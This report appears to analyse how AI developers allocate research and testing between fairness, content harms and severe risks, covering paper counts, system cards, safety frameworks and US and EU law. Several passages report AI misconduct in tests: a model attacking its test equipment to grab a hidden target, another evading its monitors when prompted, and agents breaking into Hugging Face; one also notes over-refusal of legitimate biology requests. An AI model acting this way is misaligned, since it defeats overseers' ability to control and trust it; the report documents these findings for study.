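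A second language model from a different developer agreed with 98% of the first-round decisions to keep or drop a paper. It agreed with 85% of the second-round decisions, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since most candidates passed. Errors in these decisions could explain a lead of 69 papers, but the steep rise in safety research is far too large for them to explain.

Silva and Oduro say they draw on Sylvia Wynter, a theorist in Black studies, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity. From this they predicted that safety research would leave racial harm to other fields, and they specified which results would count against this prediction.

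The results matched the authors' predictions. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Part of this pattern follows from the method, as the authors acknowledge, because their rules classify most work on social bias as ethics. The concentration at ethics conferences doesn't depend on those rules, but it doesn't establish the cause they propose, since researchers may submit papers on race to conferences where they expect interested reviewers.

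The same study found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The coding rules widen this gap too. A mention of catastrophic risk did not count by itself, so an abstract about preventing a pandemic weapon could fall among the 89% that mention no such harm, while ethics papers are classified as such because they study harm to people. But few of the safety papers study catastrophes, so the rule about catastrophic risk probably explains only part of the difference. The abstracts of 37% of safety papers describe no harm of any kind.

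Both studies found that researchers seldom study AI systems in everyday use. About 1% of the safety papers in the conference study collect data from participants, and 0.8% examine a deployed system, while 94% rely on automated measurements. Among the ethics papers, 10% collect data from participants and 5% examine a deployed system.

### What safety papers study

Most of the conference papers on safety are about methods that could help with many kinds of harm. Of the 2,182 papers, 761 cover interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Another 422 describe red teaming, and 398 propose ways to train models to behave as intended.

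Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, cover the topics closest to severe harm. Fourteen are about models that scheme or deceive, 11 test for dangerous capabilities, two propose ways to control a model that may be working against its developer, and one addresses biological risk. Over the same six years, the conferences accepted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, more than 60 times as many.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because red teaming and alignment training can also help prevent severe harm. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops and industry reports, and companies publish many of their dangerous-capability tests in their own documents. Still, safety papers can outnumber ethics papers even if research has not shifted to the same degree from fairness to catastrophic harm.

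In an older count limited to company research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, so their count does not cover fairness.

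| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of system that are safer by design | 2 |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
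| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest group shows how hard it is to match a research topic with a kind of harm. In the standard method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to insult people. More advanced versions are meant for supervising models whose work people can't judge for themselves. The 31 papers may therefore contribute to product quality, content policy and the prevention of severe harm, but nobody has measured how much they contribute to each.

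Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three topics: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They were more optimistic about control, which they thought companies would take up if outside researchers showed that it worked. They also expected more research on power-seeking if AI systems began to show it. Their count ends two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether such incidents have changed what companies study.

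Small errors in the search also matter when there are only 80 papers. The first version of the report missed relevant papers because of a bug in the authors' code. Even the corrected table shows no research on interactions between AI systems, although DeepMind had published work on the subject. One of those papers, "Melting Pot 2.0", had none of the search terms in its title.

### From papers to effort

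A topic's share of published papers can differ greatly from its share of a company's money or staff time. If the human-feedback papers in the older count were mainly product research and were removed, the share of papers on tests for dangerous capabilities would rise from 11% to 18%, even though no one's work had changed.

Giving each paper a single label causes a similar problem. A paper might describe how to train a chatbot to refuse requests for racist jokes and for instructions for making nerve gas, and check whether it wrongly refuses people who write in a minority dialect more often. Such a paper covers content policy, severe harm and fairness. The classifier used by Strauss and colleagues would assign it to one category, quite possibly alignment, and the fairness work would not be counted.

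Companies also leave research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that details of a defence can help attackers defeat it, which makes research on resistance to hostile inputs especially likely to stay private. They also note that a technique that improves both safety and performance may help a competitor. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have reasons to withhold findings about the harm their products cause, because evidence of bias or manipulation could expose them to lawsuits. Papers on both severe harm and fairness are therefore likely to be missing, and there is no good way to tell which group is missing more.

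Some of the missing work is public in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded. A team could spend months testing whether a model helps with biological weapons and report the results in a system card without adding to the company's total.

The available counts also end too early to describe companies' present priorities. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the company study, uses the same papers and still ends in March 2025, almost a year and a half before OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capabilities "Critical". The conference data run to the end of 2025, but Silva and Oduro left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their papers.

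Fairness work may also have become routine engineering. The fair-lending units at American banks test models as part of their normal work and have no need to publish the results. A technology company that builds a fairness measure into its software for comparing product versions might publish one paper when the measure is new and none afterward, while engineers keep using it. Papers on bias could then become rarer even if companies tested as much as before or more.

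There is little direct evidence that this has happened at the large AI developers. The recommender-system engineers interviewed in 2022 spent little of their time on fairness, which suggests it had not become a large part of ordinary engineering at their companies. Records of how many models a company tests for bias, and how many it changes as a result, would be much better evidence than the number of papers it publishes.

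## Which harms are tested before release, and which can stop one?

Developers report much of the testing that never reaches a research paper in the documents they publish with a new model. Large developers test for bias, breaches of content policy and severe harm. But with few exceptions, severe harm is the only category for which they have set in advance what they must do about a bad result. A poor score on bias or self-harm may well lead to more training, but the company decides that case by case.

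### What developers report about bias and content

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources on their own. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

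Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A developer that published no evaluation of bias, for example, got 0, and one that wrote only "we check for bias" got 1. A developer that gave a concrete result, such as a percentage score on a named test, got 2. It got 3 if it also explained the test well enough for a reader to understand or repeat it. Two annotators independently scored the same 390 items and gave identical scores on 85% of them.

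The score measures how much a developer discloses, so a company could get 3 for describing a poor test thoroughly, or 0 for careful work it never published.

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation | Average score, companies' release reports | Outside tests of Google's models | Outside tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 2.8 (27 tests) | 2.8 (29 tests) |
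| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.97 | 2.7 (127 tests) | 2.9 (101 tests) |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 0.70 | 3.0 (42 tests) | 2.9 (36 tests) |

Across all seven subjects, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers scored every release report on all seven subjects, giving a 0 for any it didn't mention, but scored outside studies only on the subjects they covered. They also found most outside papers by searching for these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, and a peer-reviewed paper about bias will nearly always explain how it measured bias. The table's first column is better evidence of neglect, because it shows that two-thirds of release reports had no evaluation of bias.

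The largest developers mostly did better than the average company. Google scored 2.0 on both bias and sensitive content. OpenAI scored 1.47 on bias and 1.29 on sensitive content, and Anthropic scored 1.22 and 1.33. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0 on every subject.

Reuel and colleagues also report that disclosure has declined, especially on bias and environmental costs. Combining their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly figures:

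| Year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Reporting on bias fell most between 2023 and 2024, when the number of models almost doubled. The researchers found that some established companies were reporting less, though new developers that disclose little could also have pulled the average down. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The decline may not have lasted. In the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias rose to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, although only 11 models came out in that quarter.

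In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said sensitive content gets intensive testing, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another thought businesses worried about toxic output because it could damage their reputation, and saw a weaker link between bias and reputation. Interviewees also complained that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it don't exist. The sample is small, but the remark about downplaying bias suggests that some companies test for it more than they report.

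The study cannot show whether developers moved their effort from bias to severe harm, because the researchers excluded biosecurity and similar subjects, as well as reports that outside organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in cooperation with developers. To compare the two trends, someone would have to score reports on weapons and cyberattacks from the same period on the same scale.

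### What the latest system cards add

System cards cover part of what the study left out. The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and the executive summaries of two Anthropic *System Cards*, one for Claude Opus 5.5 and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three cards date from September 2026. A few details come from Anthropic's other recent documents. For each kind of harm, the table lists what the companies test, how they test it, and whether they have committed to act on a particular result. The cards may include tests that the table does not list.

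For Google, the comparison covers only the release of Gemini 4 Carbon and does not include its test results. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models from all three companies, so the table describes the position in September.

| Harm | What they test | How | What a result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | Stereotyped answers; even-handedness between political views | Set questions and political prompts | No stated trigger |
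| Breaches of content policy | Hate, self-harm, sexual material, violence, protection of under-18s | Difficult requests and long simulated conversations | More training or new safeguards, if the company chooses |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model could help someone make a known or new weapon | Tests of knowledge and skill, followed by an overall judgement | Required safeguards at a named level |
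| Cyberattacks | Whether the model can find and exploit security holes | Tasks on real or practice software | At OpenAI's "Critical" level, safeguards even inside the company |
| Loss of control and AI self-improvement | Whether the model oversteps its permissions, deceives users or speeds up AI research | Simulated office and coding work; measures of research speed | Required tests before wide internal use at OpenAI; a named research-speed measure at Anthropic |

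"Bias" in a system card often means something other than a difference between groups of users. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it trains and evaluates Claude for bias by the standard of political even-handedness. Its automated test, which it ran on six models, measures whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality, so a chatbot could pass and still suggest worse-paid jobs to women.

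Anthropic also uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which comes closer to measuring fairness between groups. A question might describe a man and a woman who both apply to work at a garage, then ask which one knows nothing about cars. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that repeatedly picks the woman shows a stereotype. A good score suggests that the model avoids stereotypes in quiz answers, but it is weak evidence of how the model would rank CVs.

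OpenAI gives fairness even less prominence. Its overview of Astra, also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026), lists the seven most important things to know about the launch. They cover cyberattacks, resistance to misuse, the model's own conduct, monitoring and high-risk conversations, including those with teenagers. None concerns unequal treatment of groups. OpenAI's fixed set of "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help, covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks.

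OpenAI tests content policy in more detail. It takes difficult conversations from real use, including some that earlier models handled badly, and measures how often Astra's answers stay within policy. For mental health and self-harm, it also uses a simulated user who reacts to the model's answers, so a conversation that begins safely can become riskier, and every answer counts toward the result. OpenAI runs the main tests without outside filters, which could hide problems in the model itself. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories for users under 18.

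These tests influence what OpenAI does, but the rules are loose. OpenAI says the tests ensure that the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but its account does not give the score a model needs to meet it. OpenAI also monitors the same categories after launch and adjusts the safeguards "as appropriate".

Anthropic had the discretion to release Claude Opus 5.5 despite mixed test results. In longer conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than the previous Opus model but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal drugs. Anthropic described its performance in this area as broadly comparable to its predecessor's.

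Anthropic found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had become worse in some responses about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement on child safety. It dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) on its website claude.ai, and said it would work on the problem in later training. This was probably a fast response, but a jobs website that builds its own assistant on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get the fix.

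In one of OpenAI's tests for loss of control, the model has to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI chose extremely hard tasks and planted a second hidden text in the equipment that runs the test, where the model was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3% of the time.

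OpenAI warns that this test covers only two planted targets and doesn't prove that Astra will stay within every limit. It also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers told it to try, which makes good monitoring results less certain.

The timing of outside testing also differs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two organisations that tested the model before release, METR and Frontier Design. The outside evaluations of bias that Reuel and colleagues collected were done after release, when they could still lead a company to correct a model but could no longer delay its launch.

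### From a test result to a required safeguard

Frontier safety frameworks differ in their details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The company identifies a way in which a model could contribute to severe harm and describes the level of ability that would make this a serious danger. This level is the threshold.
2. Staff measure what the model can do. They may turn off filters or use a version with less safety training, because a model that refuses to answer could still have the knowledge.
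3. Senior staff compare the results with the threshold. They usually have to weigh several tests, expert opinions and known weaknesses in the model.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, or the company can't confidently rule it out, the framework requires stronger safeguards.
5. Testers try to defeat those safeguards, for example with jailbreaks.
6. Company leaders release the model to everyone, limit it to approved users, or keep it back until the safeguards are good enough.

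A capability test therefore works in almost the opposite way to a content test. A high score means that the model is better at something dangerous, and that score creates the obligation.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. One at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its most capable model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty.

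The company released that model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Fable may refuse to help a biologist with a dangerous virus even if the work is legitimate, but the biologist can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November, according to TecAdmin, and says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

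OpenAI's Astra crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. Once Astra looked likely to become Critical, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, restricted access to them, and monitored everything the model did with software tools, using a system that alerts people who can stop a task. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

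OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and release. A severe-harm test can therefore hold up work before there is a product to release. Customers may also get only part of what the company has built. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI had restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

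Google also limited the initial release of Gemini 4 Carbon. It gave cyber defenders access first through its Fairwind programme and worked with the US government on pre-release testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). That report does not link the limited release to a particular threshold in Google's framework.

The third step, where people interpret the results, is the easiest to criticise. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models and that the company was "going on vibes". But he accepted its decision to judge Opus 5 largely by comparing it with the more capable Mythos 5. This is sensible when the two models are similar, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it would repeat the mistake with every model it compares with it.

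A company can also act without a formal threshold. In both September summaries, Anthropic lists its cyber tests separately from those under its Responsible Scaling Policy and names no cyber level equivalent to CB-1. It still blocks risky cyber requests and limits access to Mythos. Where a threshold exists, a company can still release a model that crosses it if certain conditions are met, so the existence of thresholds doesn't show how often they have changed a company's decision.

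### Which harms have a threshold

Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which can include AI that speeds up its own development. Coverage of the four CBRN categories can be uneven, though. Anthropic's CB levels cover chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise tracks chemical and biological risks, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but classes nuclear and radiological risks as subjects for further research.

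A threshold for self-improvement can be based on the pace of work inside the company. Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the speed at which the company develops new models. In September, it concluded that its measurements did not show this for Opus 5.5 and that outside tests supported the same conclusion.

There is no threshold of this kind for most harms that users meet in ordinary life, including stereotypes, unequal performance, hate speech, bad responses about self-harm and political bias. Companies differ on how they treat manipulation. OpenAI handles persuasion largely through its usage rules, while Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it covers.

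Silva and Oduro report two exceptions that cover discrimination. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and develops models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework, and an independent AI ethics committee must review models that raise this risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes.

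NVIDIA's rule is stronger than Cohere's because a mandatory review gives staff a specific next step, although a committee can still approve the model. Silva and Oduro describe Cohere's framework as covering discriminatory outcomes, but they mention no action that the company must take when it finds them. Neither rule, as they describe it, specifies how large a difference between groups is too large.

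### Should discrimination have a threshold?

Companies have a reasonable case for reserving thresholds for severe harms. If a model rates women's CVs too low, its developer can retrain it or customers can stop using it for hiring, but updating a model after it has helped somebody start an epidemic will not bring the disease under control. Some bias also appears only once people use a product, so the developer can't find all of it before release.

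Thresholds also have drawbacks. The safeguards they trigger block some harmless requests, which delays users who have a good reason to ask about viruses or security holes. Every large model probably shows some bias on some test, so a rule that stopped a release for any measurable bias would stop nearly every release. Companies would then either ignore the rule or choose easier tests.

But the argument about correction applies better to systems than to people. A company can fix a hiring tool in March, but an applicant the tool wrongly rejected in January may already have lost their home. Similarly, a change to a system prompt comes too late for someone who has died from self-harm. Harms that could be corrected can also continue for years if nobody measures them, and two-thirds of the release reports Reuel and colleagues examined had no evaluation of bias.

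Silva and Oduro apply their argument about who defines catastrophe to these thresholds. They point out that most frameworks require no safeguard when a model performs worse for a racial group, spreads stereotypes widely or disadvantages Black users in housing, jobs or criminal justice. They add that frameworks influence which tests people build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published. Their claim about the frameworks is well founded. The wider claim about research is plausible but harder to prove, because research topics can also attract funding for other reasons.

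The law or a customer's contract may require a company to act on discrimination even if the company has set no threshold. But without a threshold, the company has made no commitment of its own before seeing the result. Such a commitment is most useful when a launch date is close. In the example of the imagined jobs website, the manager could ignore a gap between men and women because nobody had decided beforehand how big a gap would justify a six-week delay.

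A fairness test can use a numerical threshold. American employment regulators adopted a rough one in 1978, the "four-fifths rule". They generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women for interview, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold. Both this threshold and California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries are somewhat arbitrary.

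This kind of threshold fits a finished hiring tool much better than a general-purpose model, whose developer doesn't know which applicants the jobs website will attract, what instructions it will give the model or which vacancies it will offer. Reuel and colleagues accept that bias depends on context but argue that tests on the underlying model still give useful warnings. A model that consistently prefers men's names in standard CV tests deserves a closer look, even if the size of the gap will be different in a product.

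So there is a good case against letting one bias score stop the release of a whole general-purpose model, but a weaker case for having no trigger at all. A bad result could require a review like NVIDIA's, a published explanation, or a second round of tests by outsiders. The developer could also release the model but forbid its use in hiring until the gap is small enough. Anthropic already blocks some biology tasks in a model it offers to the general public. A ban on use in hiring would be harder to enforce than a block on questions about viruses, because a request to summarise a CV looks much the same whether it comes from an employer or the person who wrote it.

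## Why do companies put effort where they do?

People who do responsible-AI work say that their employers respond most readily to bad publicity and legal duties. These pressures differ between fairness, content policy and severe harms. A chatbot's offensive answer can become news within hours. Unequal treatment often emerges only through a study or a lawsuit, and American regulators have recently stopped looking for much of it. Severe harms have attracted new laws, but several of the largest developers wrote rules on these harms before any law required it, so something else must also have motivated those companies.

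### Six reasons to give fairness priority

Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people between July and September 2023: ten scientists or engineers, four managers or executives, and two people who worked on products. They asked what had led companies to put more resources into fairness work in the past, and the answers fell into six themes.

| Theme | How it has helped | Who can use it | What can go wrong |
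|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attention | Bad press, public awareness and customers' demands make the work urgent | Journalists, customers, consultants, people who run databases of AI failures | Companies hide their efforts for fear of criticism |
| Regulation | Fines and lawsuits make neglect expensive | Lawmakers and regulators | Unclear rules discourage testing |
| Funding and structure | Grants, non-profit status or steady profits leave room for slow work | Founders, investors, staff who apply for grants | Companies cut back in a downturn |
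| Business success | Fairness can win customers or set a company apart from its rivals | Staff who can make the business case | Companies claim more than they do |
| Culture and individuals | A convinced executive or a persistent employee gets the work started | Executives, employees, teachers | The work stalls when these people burn out or leave |
| Ease | Teams accept changes that fit their existing tools and schedules | Fairness staff, researchers | Small fixes take the place of larger ones |

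All 16 interviewees mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned compliance with the law. Several kept examples of other companies' failures so they could show them to colleagues who needed persuading. One interviewee said that companies worry even about weak lawsuits, because discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, could reveal embarrassing information.

Publicity can also make companies secretive. An employee of a social media company said the company worked on fairness but was too afraid of criticism to talk about this work or do anything visible. A newspaper report exposing one company's biased product may therefore lead other companies to test more but publish less.

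Regulation, too, can encourage or discourage responsible-AI work. Some rules restrict the collection of data on gender or race, which testers need to compare groups, and one interviewee got around this by collecting pronouns. One person at a large financial company said it already followed a stricter standard than the law required, in case the rules changed. Another, also at a large financial company, saw possible new laws as a reason not to go beyond the current ones, because a future rule might conflict with whatever the company had built.

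Seven interviewees said that well-known companies had given rivals an opportunity by mistreating or closing their own responsible-AI teams. Competing on responsibility costs a smaller company less than competing on the size of its models. But another interviewee pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsible-AI work is enough, so a company can claim to lead without doing much.

Ease matters because fairness staff often have to bargain with product teams. One described "time-boxes", in which a product team delays its launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it is working on the problem. Product teams like having an end date, but they only have to show effort, so users may still get a biased product. The imagined jobs website could work on the problem for its six weeks and still launch with much of the gap between men and women.

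These accounts are recollections from people the researchers found largely through personal networks, social media and referrals, and two of the three researchers worked for a company in the same field. The accounts are good evidence of which arguments fairness staff find useful, but much weaker evidence of how much each argument changes a budget. The interviewees' listed industries include finance, health care and entertainment, and the paper identifies no employer as a developer of large AI models. One interviewee said that arguments about long-term benefit, rather than compliance, could lead some people who care deeply about AI safety to care about fairness too.

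A larger survey from the same year suggests that few companies found these arguments compelling. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* reports that fewer than half of its 1,240 respondents, all at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million, thought their organisation was prepared to invest adequately. The article explains that the return on this investment is hard to see because a company that finds a problem before launch has nothing dramatic to show for it, and one that barely looks may find no problems.

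### What practitioners notice first

Law also affects which problems practitioners notice. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, Europeans often said they had learnt about privacy and security from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Many practitioners in the United States and Britain started from company policies and public debate. Australians mentioned their government's AI principles, which suggests that even voluntary guidance can direct attention.

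Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared how practitioners prioritise different concerns. Enforceable law may help explain this, since privacy rules with large fines existed before most rules on AI. Customers also complain about privacy, so the law may not be the only reason.

Fairness ranked fairly high in surveys published in 2022 and 2023, but surveys from 2024 and 2025 placed it below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. Deng and colleagues think the surveys' different samples and settings probably explain this apparent decline. The 2022 survey also included members of the public, who were more inclined than practitioners to put safety and privacy first. "Safety" is a broad principle in these surveys, so a high rank for it doesn't show that respondents were thinking of severe harms such as biological weapons.

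People can also rank an issue highly without putting much effort into it. The recommender-system engineers who spent little time on fairness might still have placed it near the top of a list.

### What the law requires

Laws differ in whether they require a company to prevent a harm, report it, or respond to complaints about it. The table covers some of the main American and European rules as of early December 2026.

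| Harm | Law | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | US credit law | Do not discriminate between borrowers | A rule in effect since July 2026 drops disparate impact; a lawsuit challenges it |
| Discrimination | US employment law | Avoid intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact | In force, with little federal enforcement on disparate impact |
| Discrimination | Colorado's automated-decision law | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review | Starts on 1 January 2027; a court order limits enforcement |
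| Content | US Take It Down Act | Platforms remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Platform duty since May 2026 |
| Content | California's companion-chatbot law | A procedure for conversations about suicide, and protections for minors | Since January 2026 |
| Content | Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | Disclosure, age checks, and protections for minors | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
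| Severe harm | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Since January 2026 |
| Severe harm | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Severe harm | EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

### Discrimination law has weakened in the United States

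Fair-lending law in the United States is the best example of a law that made companies test for bias, and American banks have fair-lending units to do this work. Black and colleagues conclude that banks do it mainly because regulators inspect them. They add that recent proposals against algorithmic discrimination almost never include inspections.

In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later went further with its rule on credit discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).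 It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A scoring formula that doesn't use race but rejects more Black applicants for reasons unrelated to repayment will seldom produce such evidence.

Lenders still have reasons to test. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep testing because disparate impact can still make them liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A lawsuit described in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* could also overturn the new rule. If inspections matter as much as the interviewees believed, testing should decline first at lenders that offer car loans or credit cards but no mortgages, in states without their own disparate-impact laws. Researchers could check this prediction by repeating the interviews.

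Employment law has changed less on paper. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main statute in 1991, so a presidential order can't remove it. But the federal employment agency told its staff in 2025 to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, so much of the pressure on companies now comes from private lawsuits. In one, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. In May 2025, a federal judge let him pursue an age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

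Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required much more. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and those using high-risk systems would have had to assess the systems' effects every year. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists both duties among those the new law drops, along with a duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days.

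An employer's screening tool might reject 65 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men. Under the new law, each rejected woman gets an explanation within 30 days. She can correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, get a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision. The reviewer may well catch individual mistakes. But none of these steps requires the employer to compare rejection rates for women and men, which is the only way to see the gap.

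Colorado's new AI law also gives developers of general-purpose models an incentive to restrict how customers use them. The law excludes such a model if the developer does not configure or market it for important decisions and prohibits that use in its usage rules, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Writing that prohibition may cost a developer less than testing how the model ranks CVs.

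Even this narrower law may start late. Colorado adopted its final rules in November, and xAI, which is challenging the law, has 28 days from their adoption to ask the court to block enforcement, though it may choose not to, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI files that motion, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on it. Federal officials are also pushing against such laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The privacy group EPIC says the commission has no authority to override state law.

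### Content laws name the material and the people to protect

Legislators have been more willing to act on intimate images and children's safety. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires sites that host users' posts to remove such images, but that requirement puts less direct pressure on a company whose image generator shows a picture only to the person who requested it.

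California's companion-chatbot law lets injured users sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Colorado's proposed chatbot rules included annual reports and safeguards against certain content and interactions, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). A product manager can turn most of these duties into a list of features. It is harder to do this with a duty to avoid unjustified disparate impact, because someone first has to decide which groups to compare and what counts as a justification.

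Older law also influences where companies put effort. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI launched parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up the work, though press coverage and regulators' questions came at the same time.

Law can also make content testing harder, much as limits on data about race and gender hinder fairness tests. American law on child sexual abuse material has no clear exception for testers, so a company can't simply prompt its image model to find out whether it can produce such material.

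### Laws on severe harm followed company practice

Banks built fair-lending programmes because the law required them to. Companies mostly began their work on severe harms before the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for these harms in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. California's law came more than a year later. It requires companies to follow the framework they publish, but leaves them considerable freedom over what to put in it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York's law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

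A participant in Wang and colleagues' interviews about fairness said that companies that don't act voluntarily are likely to face stricter rules, which gives them a reason to act early. The same reason could apply to severe harm. Many founders and employees of these companies also believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some joined for that reason. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

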